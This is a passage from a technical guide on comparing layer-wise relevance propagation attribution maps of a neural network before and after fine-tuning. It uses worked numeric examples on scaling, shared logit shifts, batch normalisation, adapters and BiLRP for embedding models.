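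The preprint also reports five updates with an error of exactly zero and treats these as a check that the method works. Three of the five changed only how a nearest-neighbour classifier searches its stored examples, which should leave every prediction the same, so the error would be zero with any explanation method. The preprint also contains leftover citation markers from a chatbot, so its numbers should be treated with some caution. With LRP, checking each map against its own logit as well is safer, because two maps that lose the same amount of relevance will pass a check on D alone.

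### The worked example after fine-tuning

Suppose fine-tuning changes the small network's output weights from (2, 1) to (1, 3) and leaves the hidden layer alone. For the same image, h₁ is still 3 and h₂ is still 1, but the score is now

f = h₁ + 3h₂ = 6

The hidden neurons each start with relevance 3, compared with 6 and 1 in the native model. Under LRP-0, h₁ passes 2 to the object pixel and 1 to the background pixel. The shares from h₂ are still 2 and −1, so it passes 6 to the object pixel and −3 to the background pixel. The modified map is therefore (8, −2). Under z-plus, h₂ passes all of its relevance to the object pixel, so the map is (5, 1).

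| Rule | Pixel | Native | Modified | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | Object | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| LRP-0 | Background | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| z-plus | Object | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| z-plus | Background | 2 | 1 | −1 |

Both difference maps sum to −1, the change in the logit, but the object has a net gain in relevance only under LRP-0. The object loses 2 through h₁ under both rules. Through h₂ it gains 4 under LRP-0 and 2 under z-plus, because LRP-0 also assigns the object the relevance that offsets the background's negative contribution. The background loses relevance under both rules, but it becomes evidence against the class only under LRP-0.

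Both accounts satisfy conservation, so it can't be used to decide which is better. Choosing between them requires a test that changes the pixels and measures the score.

### The difference map as an explanation of its own

D is also the LRP map of a single, larger network. The derivation is made here and doesn't come from a published source.

Place the two models side by side and feed them the same image. Add one output neuron, without a bias, that takes the modified logit with weight +1 and the native logit with weight −1. Its output is

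g = f_modified − f_native

LRP starts with relevance g at this neuron. Under LRP-0, the modified logit's share is f_modified/g, so it receives f_modified. The native logit's share is −f_native/g, so it receives −f_native. In the example, g is −1, the modified logit receives 6, and the native logit receives −7.

The backward pass then runs through each model separately. The modified model starts from its own logit and produces its usual map. The native model starts from its logit with the sign reversed. The shares in the propagation rules depend on neuron outputs and weights, and not on the relevance being divided, so reversing the sign at the top reverses every value below it. The native model therefore produces −R_native. The two models share the same pixels, and each pixel adds up what it receives:

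R_modified − R_native = D

The layers inside the models can use any rule whose shares don't depend on the relevance. The argument no longer holds if a step discards negative relevance, as the last step of PA-LRP does.

The joining neuron must use LRP-0. Z-plus ignores negative contributions, so it would assign all of g to the modified model and none to the native one. With LRP-0 in the layers below, the result would be the modified map multiplied by −1/6, or about (−1.33, 0.33), which contains no information about how the native model used the pixels. LRP-ε would shrink D whenever the two logits are close, and ε = 1 would halve D in the example. Subtracting two finished maps avoids both problems.

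If every layer uses LRP-0, there is a shorter route to the same result. In a ReLU network, each map then equals gradient times input, as *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed early on. The difference between two gradients is the gradient of the difference, so

Dᵢ = xᵢ · ∂(f_modified − f_native)/∂xᵢ

Near the example image, the native model computes 3x₁ + x₂ and the modified one computes 4x₁ − 2x₂. Subtracting the native output from the modified one leaves x₁ − 3x₂, so gradient times input gives (2, −3) for the pixel values 2 and 1. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that gradient times input involves no division, so it needs no stabilising ε. It works even when the two logits are equal and g is zero.

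*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the general property linearity. If a network computes a·f₁ + b·f₂, its attributions should be the same weighted sum of the attributions for f₁ and f₂. The difference map is the case a = 1 and b = −1. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) notes that Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, also have this property.

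Sundararajan and colleagues also argue that LRP lacks implementation invariance, so two networks that compute the same function can get different maps. In the example, a single network with the original hidden layer and output weights of (−1, 2) also computes f_modified − f_native. For this network, LRP-0 again gives (2, −3), but z-plus in every layer gives (−1, 0). That assigns the whole loss to the object, whereas subtracting the two z-plus maps assigned it to the background. The derivation therefore establishes only that D is one of several valid LRP explanations of the change in the logit.

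Other ways to explain the gap between two models can produce quite different values. *i-Algebra* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2021) proposes a Shapley-based formula for one input and two models, f and f′. It takes the output of f with pixel i present minus the output of f′ with pixel i absent, and averages this difference over many sets of other pixels. The pixel and the model change in the same step, so even a pixel that neither model uses can get a nonzero value, equal to the average gap between the models. LRP-0 gives such a pixel zero in both maps, so D is also zero there.

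In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (2023), Rida, Lesot and colleagues instead train a third model to predict where two models disagree. The third model needs no access to the other two models' inner layers, but it only approximates their disagreement. It also describes regions of the input space rather than parts of one image, which could help in choosing the images for which to compute D.

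### Reading the signs

The sign of D shows only whether relevance rose or fell, so D can be positive at a pixel that is still evidence against the class.

| Native → modified | D | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 → 8 | +2 | Stronger support |
| −3 → −1 | +2 | Weaker opposition |
| −1 → 1 | +2 | Opposition became support |
| 5 → 2 | −3 | Weaker support |
| 1 → −2 | −3 | Support became opposition |
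| −1 → −4 | −3 | Stronger opposition |

The three gains look identical in a difference map, and so do the three losses. Anyone who publishes D should therefore show both original maps beside it, on the same colour scale. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) does something similar for a language model, using attention instead of LRP. Its main heatmaps use green and red to show how attention to features such as rare words changed, and an appendix shows the base and fine-tuned models separately.

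With the z-plus rule and positive logits, neither map contains negative relevance, so a gain always means stronger support. Mixed rules also tend to produce few negative values. Samek, Montavon and colleagues saw fewer in their LRP maps than in maps from integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a reference image. D is easier to read when there are few negative values, but they are few partly because the rules play down opposing evidence.

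A relevance gain doesn't mean that the model improved. In the LRP-0 example, the object's relevance rose by 2 while the score for its class fell. Relevance can rise on a copyright tag as easily as on a horse. A gain also doesn't mean that the model has started using a pixel it ignored before, since the object in that example already had a relevance of 6.

A zero in D is just as easy to misread. The object's z-plus relevance is 5 in both models, most of the score in each, so the difference map shows zero there.

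Subtraction within one model has the same drawback. *EVO-LRP* (2025) subtracts the average map over all classes from the map for one class to isolate what is specific to that class. Contrastive LRP subtracts the relevance of competing classes. In an example from *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019), penalties from two competing classes reduced the relevance of an important hidden neuron to zero, and the relevance ended up on the wrong input.

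### Numbers that summarise a pair of maps

Inspecting thousands of difference maps by eye isn't practical, so researchers reduce each pair of maps to a few numbers. For the worked example, some of these are:

| Measure | LRP-0 | z-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 2 | 0 |
| Total loss | 3 | 1 |
| Object's relevance share | 86% → 133% | 71% → 83% |
| Euclidean distance | 3.61 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.98 |

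Total gain and total loss depend on the level of detail at which they are computed. If relevance moves from one pixel to its neighbour, both totals rise, although the object's total relevance is unchanged. Summing D within each region before separating gain from loss cancels these small movements, but it also cancels any meaningful shifts of relevance inside the region.

**Relevance share** is a region's relevance divided by the map's total relevance. Under z-plus, the object's relevance stayed at 5, but its share rose from 5/7 to 5/6 because the total fell. Under LRP-0, its share exceeds 100% because the background's relevance is now negative. Shares become meaningless when the total is close to zero. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids this problem but can reverse the conclusion. By that measure, the object's LRP-0 share fell from 6/7 to 8/10.

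**Distance and correlation.** *Contrastive Explanations for Explaining Model Adaptations* (2021) compares explanations of a model before and after an adaptation by Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Its explanations describe which features would have to change to alter the prediction. They are not LRP maps, but the same measures can be used on LRP maps. Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squares of D, so it grows with the size of the logits. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the pattern of the map, which makes it easier to compare across images. Correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each map's average. Neither cosine similarity nor correlation changes when the whole map is multiplied by a positive constant, which can happen when logits are rescaled.

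**Structural similarity** (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two maps in small windows:

SSIM = (2μₙμₘ + c₁)(2σₙₘ + c₂) / ((μₙ² + μₘ² + c₁)(σₙ² + σₘ² + c₂))

Here μₙ and μₘ are the average relevances in the window for the native and modified maps, σₙ² and σₘ² are the variances, and σₙₘ is the covariance. The small constants c₁ and c₂ prevent division by zero. SSIM is 1 for identical windows, and the overall value is usually the average over all windows. Where both maps are nearly empty, the constants dominate and SSIM is close to 1, so two maps with large blank areas can have a high overall SSIM even if their relevance on the object differs. The constants are usually set from the range of possible values, which is fixed for pixel brightness but not for relevance, so a report of SSIM should state the range used.

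**Overlap of the top pixels** is the number of pixels in both top-k lists divided by the number in at least one of them. If two maps share five of their top ten pixels, the overlap is 5/15, or 0.33. Lower-ranked pixels don't affect it, and if the maps are sharp, shifting one of them by a single pixel can reduce the overlap to almost zero.

Hemmat and Fatemi rank features by absolute value, so a pixel can stay in the top ten while its relevance changes from support to opposition. They also use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are. To get distributions, they take the absolute values of the attributions, which again discards the sign, and divide by their sum.

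### What averages hide

Averaging over images can cancel real changes. If a region gains 4 in half the images and loses 4 in the other half, its average D is zero. Computing gain and loss for each image before averaging gives an average gain of 2 and an average loss of 2, which shows that the region's relevance changed. In the LoRA study of attention, the trend by layer was consistent, but the heads (the parallel attention units within a layer) varied widely.

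Averaging pixel by pixel also requires that the same pixel show the same thing in every image. Medical researchers can align brain scans to a standard brain, but photographs of horses have no common layout. Samek and colleagues avoided this problem by summing LRP relevance inside and outside the box around each object, then comparing the ratio of the two sums across the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the relevance lay inside the box. This ratio can still miss a shortcut that the model uses in only some of the pictures.

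In *IMACS*, Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022) group similar image parts before comparing models. They trained two networks to recognise five kinds of flower. For one network, half of the sunflower training pictures had watermarks at random positions. When they put watermarks on half the test images of every class, that network's accuracy was 79.6%, and the other's was 95.1%.

Schoop and colleagues cut each image into 16 squares and estimated the contributions of the most influential ones with Shapley values, not LRP. They then used a third network to cluster these squares by appearance, whereas averaging by position would have spread the watermark over the whole image. One cluster consisted almost entirely of watermarks. Its squares had high attributions in the network trained with watermarks, and most had attributions near zero in the other network. The researchers chose test images with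 a mix of correct and incorrect predictions to bring out differences, so the clusters don't show how often a difference occurs in ordinary use.

Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, applied LRP to a network they had trained to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from scans of healthy people. Among the patients the network classified as having Alzheimer's with a score above 90%, they picked the two whose relevance patterns differed most. One patient's relevance lay mainly in the temporal lobe and the other's largely in frontal areas, a difference that an average map for the whole group doesn't show.

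Böhle and colleagues also use the term "relevance gain", but they compare groups of people using the same network for everyone. Their gain is the relevance in a brain area divided by that area's average relevance in healthy people, so a gain of 1 means the relevance is equal to that average. In a difference map, a gain of 1 means that a pixel's relevance rose by one unit of the logit. Their ratio was unstable under versions of the alpha-beta rule with a large β, probably because healthy people then had so little relevance that dividing by it inflated the result.

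## Making the two maps comparable

A difference map can show gains and losses even when fine-tuning didn't change how the model uses the picture. The logits may have grown, every class's score may have risen by the same amount, or the software may store the same calculation in another form. Most of these problems are easy to fix if the analyst does so before computing the maps.

### When the logits grow

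If fine-tuning doubles all the weights in the small network's output layer, every logit doubles and the ranking of the classes stays the same. The LRP-0 map goes from (6, 1) to (12, 2), so D shows a gain at both pixels, but the balance between object and background is unchanged. The network has only become more confident. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 0.67, while 4, 2 and 0 give it 0.87. Long training tends to increase the logits in this way, because once a network classifies its training pictures correctly, larger logits lower the training loss further.

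Relevance shares remove the effect, since the object has 86% of the total and the background 14% both before and after. Raw differences are still the right choice for explaining why a logit rose, but shares show whether the balance of evidence changed. If the modified map were (12, 8), both pixels would gain similar amounts of raw relevance, 6 and 7, but the background's share would rise from 14% to 40%.

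Some researchers get shares directly by starting the backward pass from 1 instead of the logit, as *Explainable Adversarial Attacks on Coarse-to-Fine Classifiers* (2025) does. With rules that conserve relevance, every map then sums to 1 and every difference map sums to zero, so the total of D no longer matches the change in the logit. The user chooses the starting relevance, as *AudioMNIST* (2018) points out, so two papers that report "LRP relevance" may use different units.

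A pixel's share of its map's total relevance is misleading when that total is near zero or negative. A map of (6, −5.9) sums to 0.1, so its shares are 6,000% and −5,900%. A map of (1, −4) sums to −3, so the pixel that supports the class gets −33% and the pixel that opposes it gets 133%. Dividing each map by its largest value avoids both problems, but Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) warn in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* that a single noisy pixel can determine that value.

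A safer option is to divide all of a model's maps by one number, such as the average gap between its two highest logits on a fixed set of test images. This removes the effect of overall logit growth and keeps the differences between images. It also removes any real gain in confidence, so both models' divisors belong in the results.

LRP-ε is sensitive to scale inside the network as well. Doubling the weights into both hidden neurons and halving the weights out of them leaves every score unchanged. The LRP-0 and z-plus maps also stay the same, but the LRP-ε map, with ε = 1 at the hidden neurons, changes from (4, 1) to about (4.76, 1.05). This happens because ε is now smaller relative to the neurons' sums. If fine-tuning changes the size of the hidden neurons' outputs, a fixed ε absorbs a different fraction of the relevance in each model. Setting ε as a fraction of each layer's typical sum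 reduces the problem.

### When every class gains the same amount

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies from picture to picture. Suppose fine-tuning adds 3x₂ to every class logit in the small network. The background pixel x₂ has the value 1, so every logit rises by 3, and the background's relevance rises from 1 to 4 even though the probabilities stay the same.

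Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make the general argument about input gradients. Adding the same function of the image to every logit adds that function's gradient to each logit's gradient but doesn't change the training loss or its gradients. They conclude that a logit and its gradient are meaningless on their own. They don't discuss LRP, but the argument also applies to LRP-0 in ReLU networks, where relevance is the gradient times the input.

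Gradients usually highlight sensible parts of a picture, even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also contain an implicit model of what pictures of each class look like. In their experiments with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, training this implicit model to fit the data better improved the gradient maps, and training it to fit less well made them worse. Fine-tuning on a new kind of picture could plausibly change the implicit model too, and so alter a map without altering any decision.

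In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) built such a shift into VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They summed the outputs in the top-left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10, and added it to every logit. Grad-CAM maps of the logits then highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps of the probabilities didn't change. The shift was artificial and they tested only Grad-CAM, though they say the reasoning extends to LRP.

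They also note that further training wouldn't remove the shift, because the shift doesn't affect the loss. For a final layer trained on fixed features h, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the weights of class c is (p_c − y_c)h, where p_c is the predicted probability and y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both p and y sum to 1 over the classes, so the updates sum to zero and plain gradient descent never changes the average of the class weights. Two new final layers with different random starting weights will therefore keep different shared shifts, unless training includes a penalty that shrinks the weights.

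### Explaining the gap between two classes

Explaining the difference between two class logits cancels any shift shared by all the logits. This difference equals the log of the ratio of the two class probabilities, so it can't change unless the probabilities do. Explaining a probability would also remove the shift, but almost no relevance propagates back through the softmax when the model is nearly certain.

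To see the effect, call the small network's existing output "horse", with a logit of 2h₁ + h₂ = 7, and add a "dog" output with a logit of h₁ + 2h₂ = 5. The LRP-0 maps are:

| Score explained | Native | After adding 3x₂ to both logits |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | (6, 1) | (6, 4) |
| Dog | (6, −1) | (6, 2) |
| Horse minus dog | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |

The horse map on its own is misleading, because the object pixel has a relevance of 6 for "horse" but supports "dog" just as strongly. The last row shows that the difference between the two classes comes entirely from the background. Doubling the output weights would still double this row to (0, 4), so we still need to deal with scale when explaining the gap between classes.

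Gu and colleagues developed contrastive LRP for a related problem. When they used z-plus in every layer above the first, the maps for different classes were almost identical on three standard networks. For a picture containing a zebra and an elephant, the map highlighted both animals whichever class it explained. They attribute this to the pattern of active neurons, which is the same for every class. That conclusion is too broad for LRP as a whole, since *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (2019) measured better separation between classes when the rules varied by layer.

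Contrastive LRP computes a second map for the opposite of the target class and keeps the positive part of the difference:

R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_dual)

In one version, the dual map starts from all the other classes, with the target's logit divided equally among them. Another version reverses the signs of the target's output weights. To test the maps, Gu and colleagues covered a 9 × 9 patch around each map's highest point and measured how far the class's score fell. On AlexNet, the score fell by 0.162 for ordinary LRP and by 0.209 and 0.203 for the two contrastive versions. On VGG16, the contrastive versions produced only slightly larger drops than ordinary LRP (0.384 and 0.391, compared with 0.371), while guided backpropagation produced a drop of 0.448.

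Contrastive LRP is a poor choice for comparing models, however, because it doesn't divide the difference between the logits among the inputs. The dual map receives the same total as the target map, so their difference sums to zero before the method sets negative values to zero. The method also fails to remove a shift shared by both logits. In the example with z-plus, the horse map is (5, 2) and the dog map scaled to the same total is (5.6, 1.4), which gives a contrastive map of (0, 0.6). After the shift, both maps are (5, 5) and the contrastive map is (0, 0), although neither probability has changed.

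In *Finer-CAM*, Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) apply Grad-CAM to a difference between logits, z_a − γz_b, where b is a class that looks similar to a. They found by inspecting examples that subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps gives noisier results. This happens because Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero at the end. If a location has the value −1 for one class and −3 for the other, both finished maps show 0 there, so subtracting them loses the difference of 2.

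Unclipped LRP maps don't have this problem. As with two models, subtracting the two class maps gives the same result as explaining the gap with LRP-0 at the output. With z-plus in the hidden layer, for example, both methods give (1, 1). If the software discards negative relevance at the end, the analyst should explain the gap directly instead of subtracting maps, still using LRP-0 at the output.

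Finer-CAM's default γ of 0.6 would leave 40% of a shared shift in place, so comparing models requires γ = 1. Zhang and colleagues also tested different choices of class b on a dataset of 525 bird species. They masked the top 5% of pixels and measured how much more the target's probability fell than its closest rival's. The difference was 0.174 for plain Grad-CAM, 0.198 when b was the second-ranked class, and 0.174 when b was the fourth-ranked class. The test favours the second-ranked class by design, but it does show that the choice of rival affects the map, so a before-and-after comparison should use the same rival in both models, for example the native model's second-ranked class.

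### When fine-tuning replaces the final layer

With a new final layer, the two models have no logit in common. There are three ways to construct one:

| Final layer to use | What differs between the models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The native model's layer, on both | Features | It explains the old classes and may not fit the modified features |
| The modified model's layer, on both | Features | It may not fit the native features |
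| A new layer trained on the frozen native model, and the modified model's own layer | Features and final layer | D mixes two changes |

Training a new output layer on the frozen native model is usually the best basis for the main comparison, because both models then have an output layer trained on the task. Keeping the old layer makes sense only if the old classes still matter, for instance in a study of how fine-tuning affected the model's ability to recognise horses. Moving the modified model's layer onto the native features isolates the change in features, but the resulting logits may be nearly meaningless if the features have changed a lot.

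The trained layer can perform poorly on the new task. Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the frozen image encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. Accuracy was 95.3% on the 525 bird species but only 58.4% on CUB-200, another bird dataset. On CUB-200, a difference map against a well fine-tuned model would partly compare a good classifier with a poor one, so the native model's accuracy on the new task should be reported with the maps.

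The final layer's training strongly affects attribution maps, so the two models' final layers should have the same starting weights, training images, loss and training length. A neater design is to train the new final layer on the frozen native model, save that version, and begin full fine-tuning from it. The saved version then serves as the native model, and both models have the same classes from the start.

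To separate the two changes that D mixes, the analyst can compute a third map using the native features and the modified model's final layer. Subtracting the native map from the third map gives the effect of the new layer, and subtracting the third map from the modified map gives the effect of the new features. The two effects add up to D, but swapping the features before the layer would divide D differently. In the earlier example, where the output weights changed from (2, 1) to (1, 3), the hidden layer stayed the same, so all of D came from the final layer.

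Models that output embeddings (lists of numbers that describe an image) instead of class scores need another kind of target altogether.

### Which class to explain

If the two models predict different classes, explaining each model's own prediction, the default in much LRP software, produces maps for different logits. Suppose fine-tuning leaves the horse logit at 7 and raises the dog logit to 2h₁ + 3h₂ = 9. The modified model now predicts "dog", and its LRP-0 map for that class is (10, −1). Subtracting the native model's horse map gives (4, −2), even though the horse map hasn't changed.

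Explaining "horse minus dog" in both models gives a more useful answer. The native map is (0, 2) and the modified one is (−4, 2), so D is (−4, 0). The logit difference fell by 4, all of it from the object pixel, which used to support both animals equally and now supports "dog" more.

Both maps for an image should explain the same class, usually the correct label, chosen before looking at the maps. Maps that explain each model's own prediction are still useful for showing users why each model gave its answer. With these maps, it helps to report images on which the models agree separately from those on which they disagree.

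### Preprocessing and batch normalisation

Two networks that compute the same function can get different maps because their inputs use different ranges. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates this with handwritten digits. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other took values from −1 to 0, with its biases adjusted to give identical outputs. Gradient times input and a variant of LRP each produced different maps for the two networks.

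In the small network, subtracting 1 from each pixel changes the input from (2, 1) to (1, 0), and a bias of 2 on h₁ compensates for the change. The score is still 7, but the LRP-0 map falls from (6, 1) to (3, 0), and the bias receives the remaining 4.

The two models should receive identical inputs if possible, but the fine-tuning code may subtract the new dataset's average colour while the native model's code subtracts ImageNet's. If each model needs its own preprocessing, the bounded input rule solves the problem at the pixel layer, because shifting a pixel and both ends of its range by the same amount leaves its share of the relevance unchanged. The user has to supply the correct range for each model. The Zennit example in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), for instance, explicitly sets the range to −3 to 3.

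Batch normalisation raises a similar issue inside the network. After training, it applies fixed numbers to each neuron's sum z:

y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are a stored average and standard deviation, while γ and β are learned. (This γ is unrelated to LRP-γ.) Since the formula is linear, the software can fold it into the layer before it by replacing each weight w with γw/σ and the bias b with γ(b − μ)/σ + β. The network's outputs don't change. Researchers call this restructuring canonization. If the normalisation comes after the activation function, the software has to fold it into the following layer instead. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) covers both arrangements. If the following layer is a convolution that pads its input with zeros, folding into it is exact only away from the borders.

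LRP-0 gives the same map with or without folding, as long as the software treats the normalisation as a linear layer with a bias. Other choices can change the map completely. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −3 to a neuron, and the normalisation multiplies their sum of −1 by −1. Folding changes the contributions to −2 and 3, so z-plus gives all the relevance to the second input. If the software skips the normalisation layer, as Gu and colleagues did, z-plus gives all the relevance to the first.

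Motzkus, Weber and Lapuschkin (2022) measured the benefits of canonization on VGG-16 and ResNet18 in *Measurably Stronger Explanation Reliability Via Model Canonization*. Earlier work had judged these benefits only by eye. Canonization is straightforward for such networks but harder for densely connected ones such as DenseNet.

The analyst should fold each model with its own stored values. Fine-tuning can change μ and σ even when every weight is frozen, because many programs keep updating these averages on the new pictures. Using each model's own values keeps this real change in the comparison. Checking that each folded model still gives its original logits will catch most mistakes.

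### Adapters

Software can keep a LoRA adapter's two thin matrices, B and A, as a separate branch or merge their product into the frozen weights, giving W₀ + BA. The logits are the same either way, apart from rounding.

Under LRP-0, the maps are also the same. Input i receives relevance aᵢ(W₀)ᵢⱼRⱼ/zⱼ from neuron j through the original weights and aᵢ(BA)ᵢⱼRⱼ/zⱼ through the adapter, where the subscripts denote the connection from i to j. The intermediate values inside the adapter cancel, and the two terms add up to the relevance that the merged weight would give.

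Z-plus breaks this equality because it discards negative contributions before adding the branches. Suppose an adapter in the small network reads x₂ and subtracts it from h₁'s sum. The original weights still contribute x₁ + x₂, so h₁ is now x₁ = 2, and the horse logit falls from 7 to 5.

| Model | LRP-0 map | z-plus map |
|---|---|---|
| Native | (6, 1) | (5, 2) |
| Modified, adapter merged | (6, −1) | (5, 0) |
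| Modified, adapter separate | (6, −1) | (3.67, 1.33) |

The modified h₁ no longer depends on the background. With a separate adapter, z-plus still assigns the background a third of h₁'s relevance, because it includes the original positive weight but not the adapter contribution that cancels it. The difference map is (0, −2) with the merged adapter and (−1.33, −0.67) with the separate one. The second map wrongly places most of the lost relevance on the object.

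A separate adapter also violates an assumption of z-plus, since the values between its two matrices can be negative. Different pairs of matrices can also have the same product, so the map may depend on which pair training produced. Merging the adapter, including any scaling factor the software applies to it, before running LRP avoids these problems and gives the native and modified models the same layers. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) similarly merges the parallel linear branches of a block in an object detector into one convolution.

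### Settings to report

The propagation rules and their parameters have to match layer by layer. Tuning LRP-γ separately for each model, for example, would put the effect of the tuning into D. Huang, Jamonnak and colleagues (2021), in *A Visual Designer of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation Models*, fit seven common rules into one formula with ten parameters and say that no single setting is best, since it depends on the image and the user's goal. It is therefore not enough for a paper to say that it used LRP. Someone repeating a comparison would need the following:

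| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, what fine-tuning changed, and the accuracy of both on the test images |
| Images | How many, how the researchers chose them, and the preprocessing and pixel range for each model |
| Output | The class, how it was chosen for each image, and the rival class if there is one |
| Final layer | Whether the models share it, and how any new layer was trained |
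| Starting relevance | A logit, a gap between logits, a probability or 1 |
| Rules | The rule and parameters for every layer, including skip connections, attention and normalisation |
| Biases | Where their relevance goes, and how much they and ε absorb in each model |
| Structure | Whether the software folded batch normalisation and merged adapters, and the largest resulting change in any logit |
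| Scaling | Raw relevance, shares or division by one number per model, with the numbers used |
| After LRP | Any clipping, absolute values, smoothing or rounding, and whether it came before or after subtraction |
| Software | Package, version and numerical precision |

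## Comparing models that output embeddings

Many fine-tuned models have no logit to explain. CLIP's image encoder, for example, turns a picture into an embedding, which other software uses to search a photo collection or train a small classifier.

LRP can start from any single number in the embedding, but that number often has no meaning of its own. Rotating all of a model's embeddings in the same way changes the numbers in them but none of the distances between them. If fine-tuning causes such a rotation, dimension 12 of the modified model no longer corresponds to dimension 12 of the native one. The similarity of two inputs is unaffected by rotation, so it is a better output to compare. The simplest measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds up the results:

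y = Σₘ φₘ(x)φₘ(x′)

Here φₘ(x) is number m in the embedding of image x, and x′ is the second image.

### An image and a text

CLIP also has a text encoder, so it can compare an image with a caption. For a fixed caption embedding t, the similarity is Σₘ tₘφₘ(x), which has the same form as a logit whose last-layer weights are t. One ordinary LRP pass then gives the image's relevance map. If fine-tuning also changes the text encoder, t differs between the models, and D mixes the effect of that difference with the effect of changes to the image encoder. The same kind of mixing occurs when fine-tuning replaces a classifier's final layer.

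*Teaching CLIP to Count to Ten* (2023) compares the original CLIP with a version fine-tuned to count objects, using a relevance method by Chefer and colleagues instead of LRP. The number word in the caption received a larger share of the text's relevance in the fine-tuned model than in the original. The fine-tuned model's image maps highlighted all the objects to be counted, whereas the original model's maps mainly highlighted one. These results come from inspecting a few image–caption pairs.

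### How BiLRP works

A map of single pixels can't show which part of one image matched which part of the other. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, introduced BiLRP to divide the similarity among pairs of pixels, one from each image. It has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on both images.
2. For each embedding dimension, run LRP from that dimension back to the pixels, once for each image.
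3. Multiply every value in the first image's map by every value in the second image's map. This outer product is a table with a row for each pixel of the first image and a column for each pixel of the second.
4. Add up the tables for all dimensions.

The relevance of pixel i in the first image and pixel i′ in the second is therefore

Rᵢᵢ′ = Σₘ RᵢₘR′ᵢ′ₘ

where Rᵢₘ is the relevance of pixel i for dimension m.

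The small network's hidden layer can serve as an embedding with two numbers, h₁ (object plus background) and h₂ (object minus background). Image A, the earlier example, has an object pixel of 2 and a background pixel of 1, so its embedding is (3, 1). Image B has pixels of 3 and 1, so its embedding is (4, 2). Their similarity is 3 × 4 + 1 × 2 = 14. Under LRP-0, A's maps are (2, 1) for h₁ and (2, −1) for h₂, and B's are (3, 1) and (3, −1).

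| Pair | Through h₁ | Through h₂ | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A, object B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Object A, background B | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Background A, object B | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Background A, background B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 2 | 14 |

Both backgrounds lower h₂, and the product of two negative values is positive, so the two backgrounds have positive relevance through h₂. A pair of regions can thus count as evidence of similarity because both suppress the same feature.

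Eberle and colleagues derive the method from a rule that passes relevance between pairs of neurons. A pair receives relevance if both neurons are active and both influence a relevant pair in the layer above. Applying this rule directly is infeasible in a large network because the number of pairs grows with the square of the layer's size, but Eberle and colleagues prove that separate LRP passes give exactly the same result.

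They also tested BiLRP on a task with a known answer, training a small network to count the matches between two sequences of six digits. A correct explanation should connect only the matching digits. LRP-0 gave mostly correct explanations but with some spurious negative relevance, which LRP-γ with γ = 0.09 greatly reduced.

### Conservation, cost and drawing

In a ReLU network without biases, the relevance of all pairs adds up to the similarity. Biases absorb relevance from both images, and the fractions that remain multiply. If biases absorb 10% in every dimension for both images, the total is only 81% of the similarity.

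BiLRP needs two LRP passes per embedding dimension for each pair of images. Eberle and colleagues applied it to the last feature layer of VGG-16, which outputs 8,192 numbers for an image of 128 by 128 pixels, so each pair would require 16,384 passes. They added a random projection, a layer of random weights that compresses the embedding to 100 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. This reduced the number of passes to 200 per pair, or 400 to compare two models. The maps for an image can be reused in every pair that includes it.

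If the two models' embeddings have the same length, both models should use the same random projection, because different projections would produce a nonzero difference map even if the models were identical.

The full table for two images of this size has about 268 million entries. Eberle and colleagues sum the relevance within 8-by-8-pixel squares, which leaves 65,536 pairs of squares and doesn't change the total. They draw lines between the paired squares, red for positive relevance and blue for negative, with more opaque lines for larger values.

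Before drawing a figure, their software rescales each table by the typical size of its values, removes small values and caps large ones. This makes each figure readable, but two figures no longer share a scale. To compare models, the analyst should subtract one unscaled table from the other and then draw the difference.

### Gain and loss for pairs

A relevance gain for a pair means that the two regions together account for more of the similarity than before. It doesn't show which image's features changed. As with single pixels, total gain minus total loss equals the change in the output if both tables conserve relevance.

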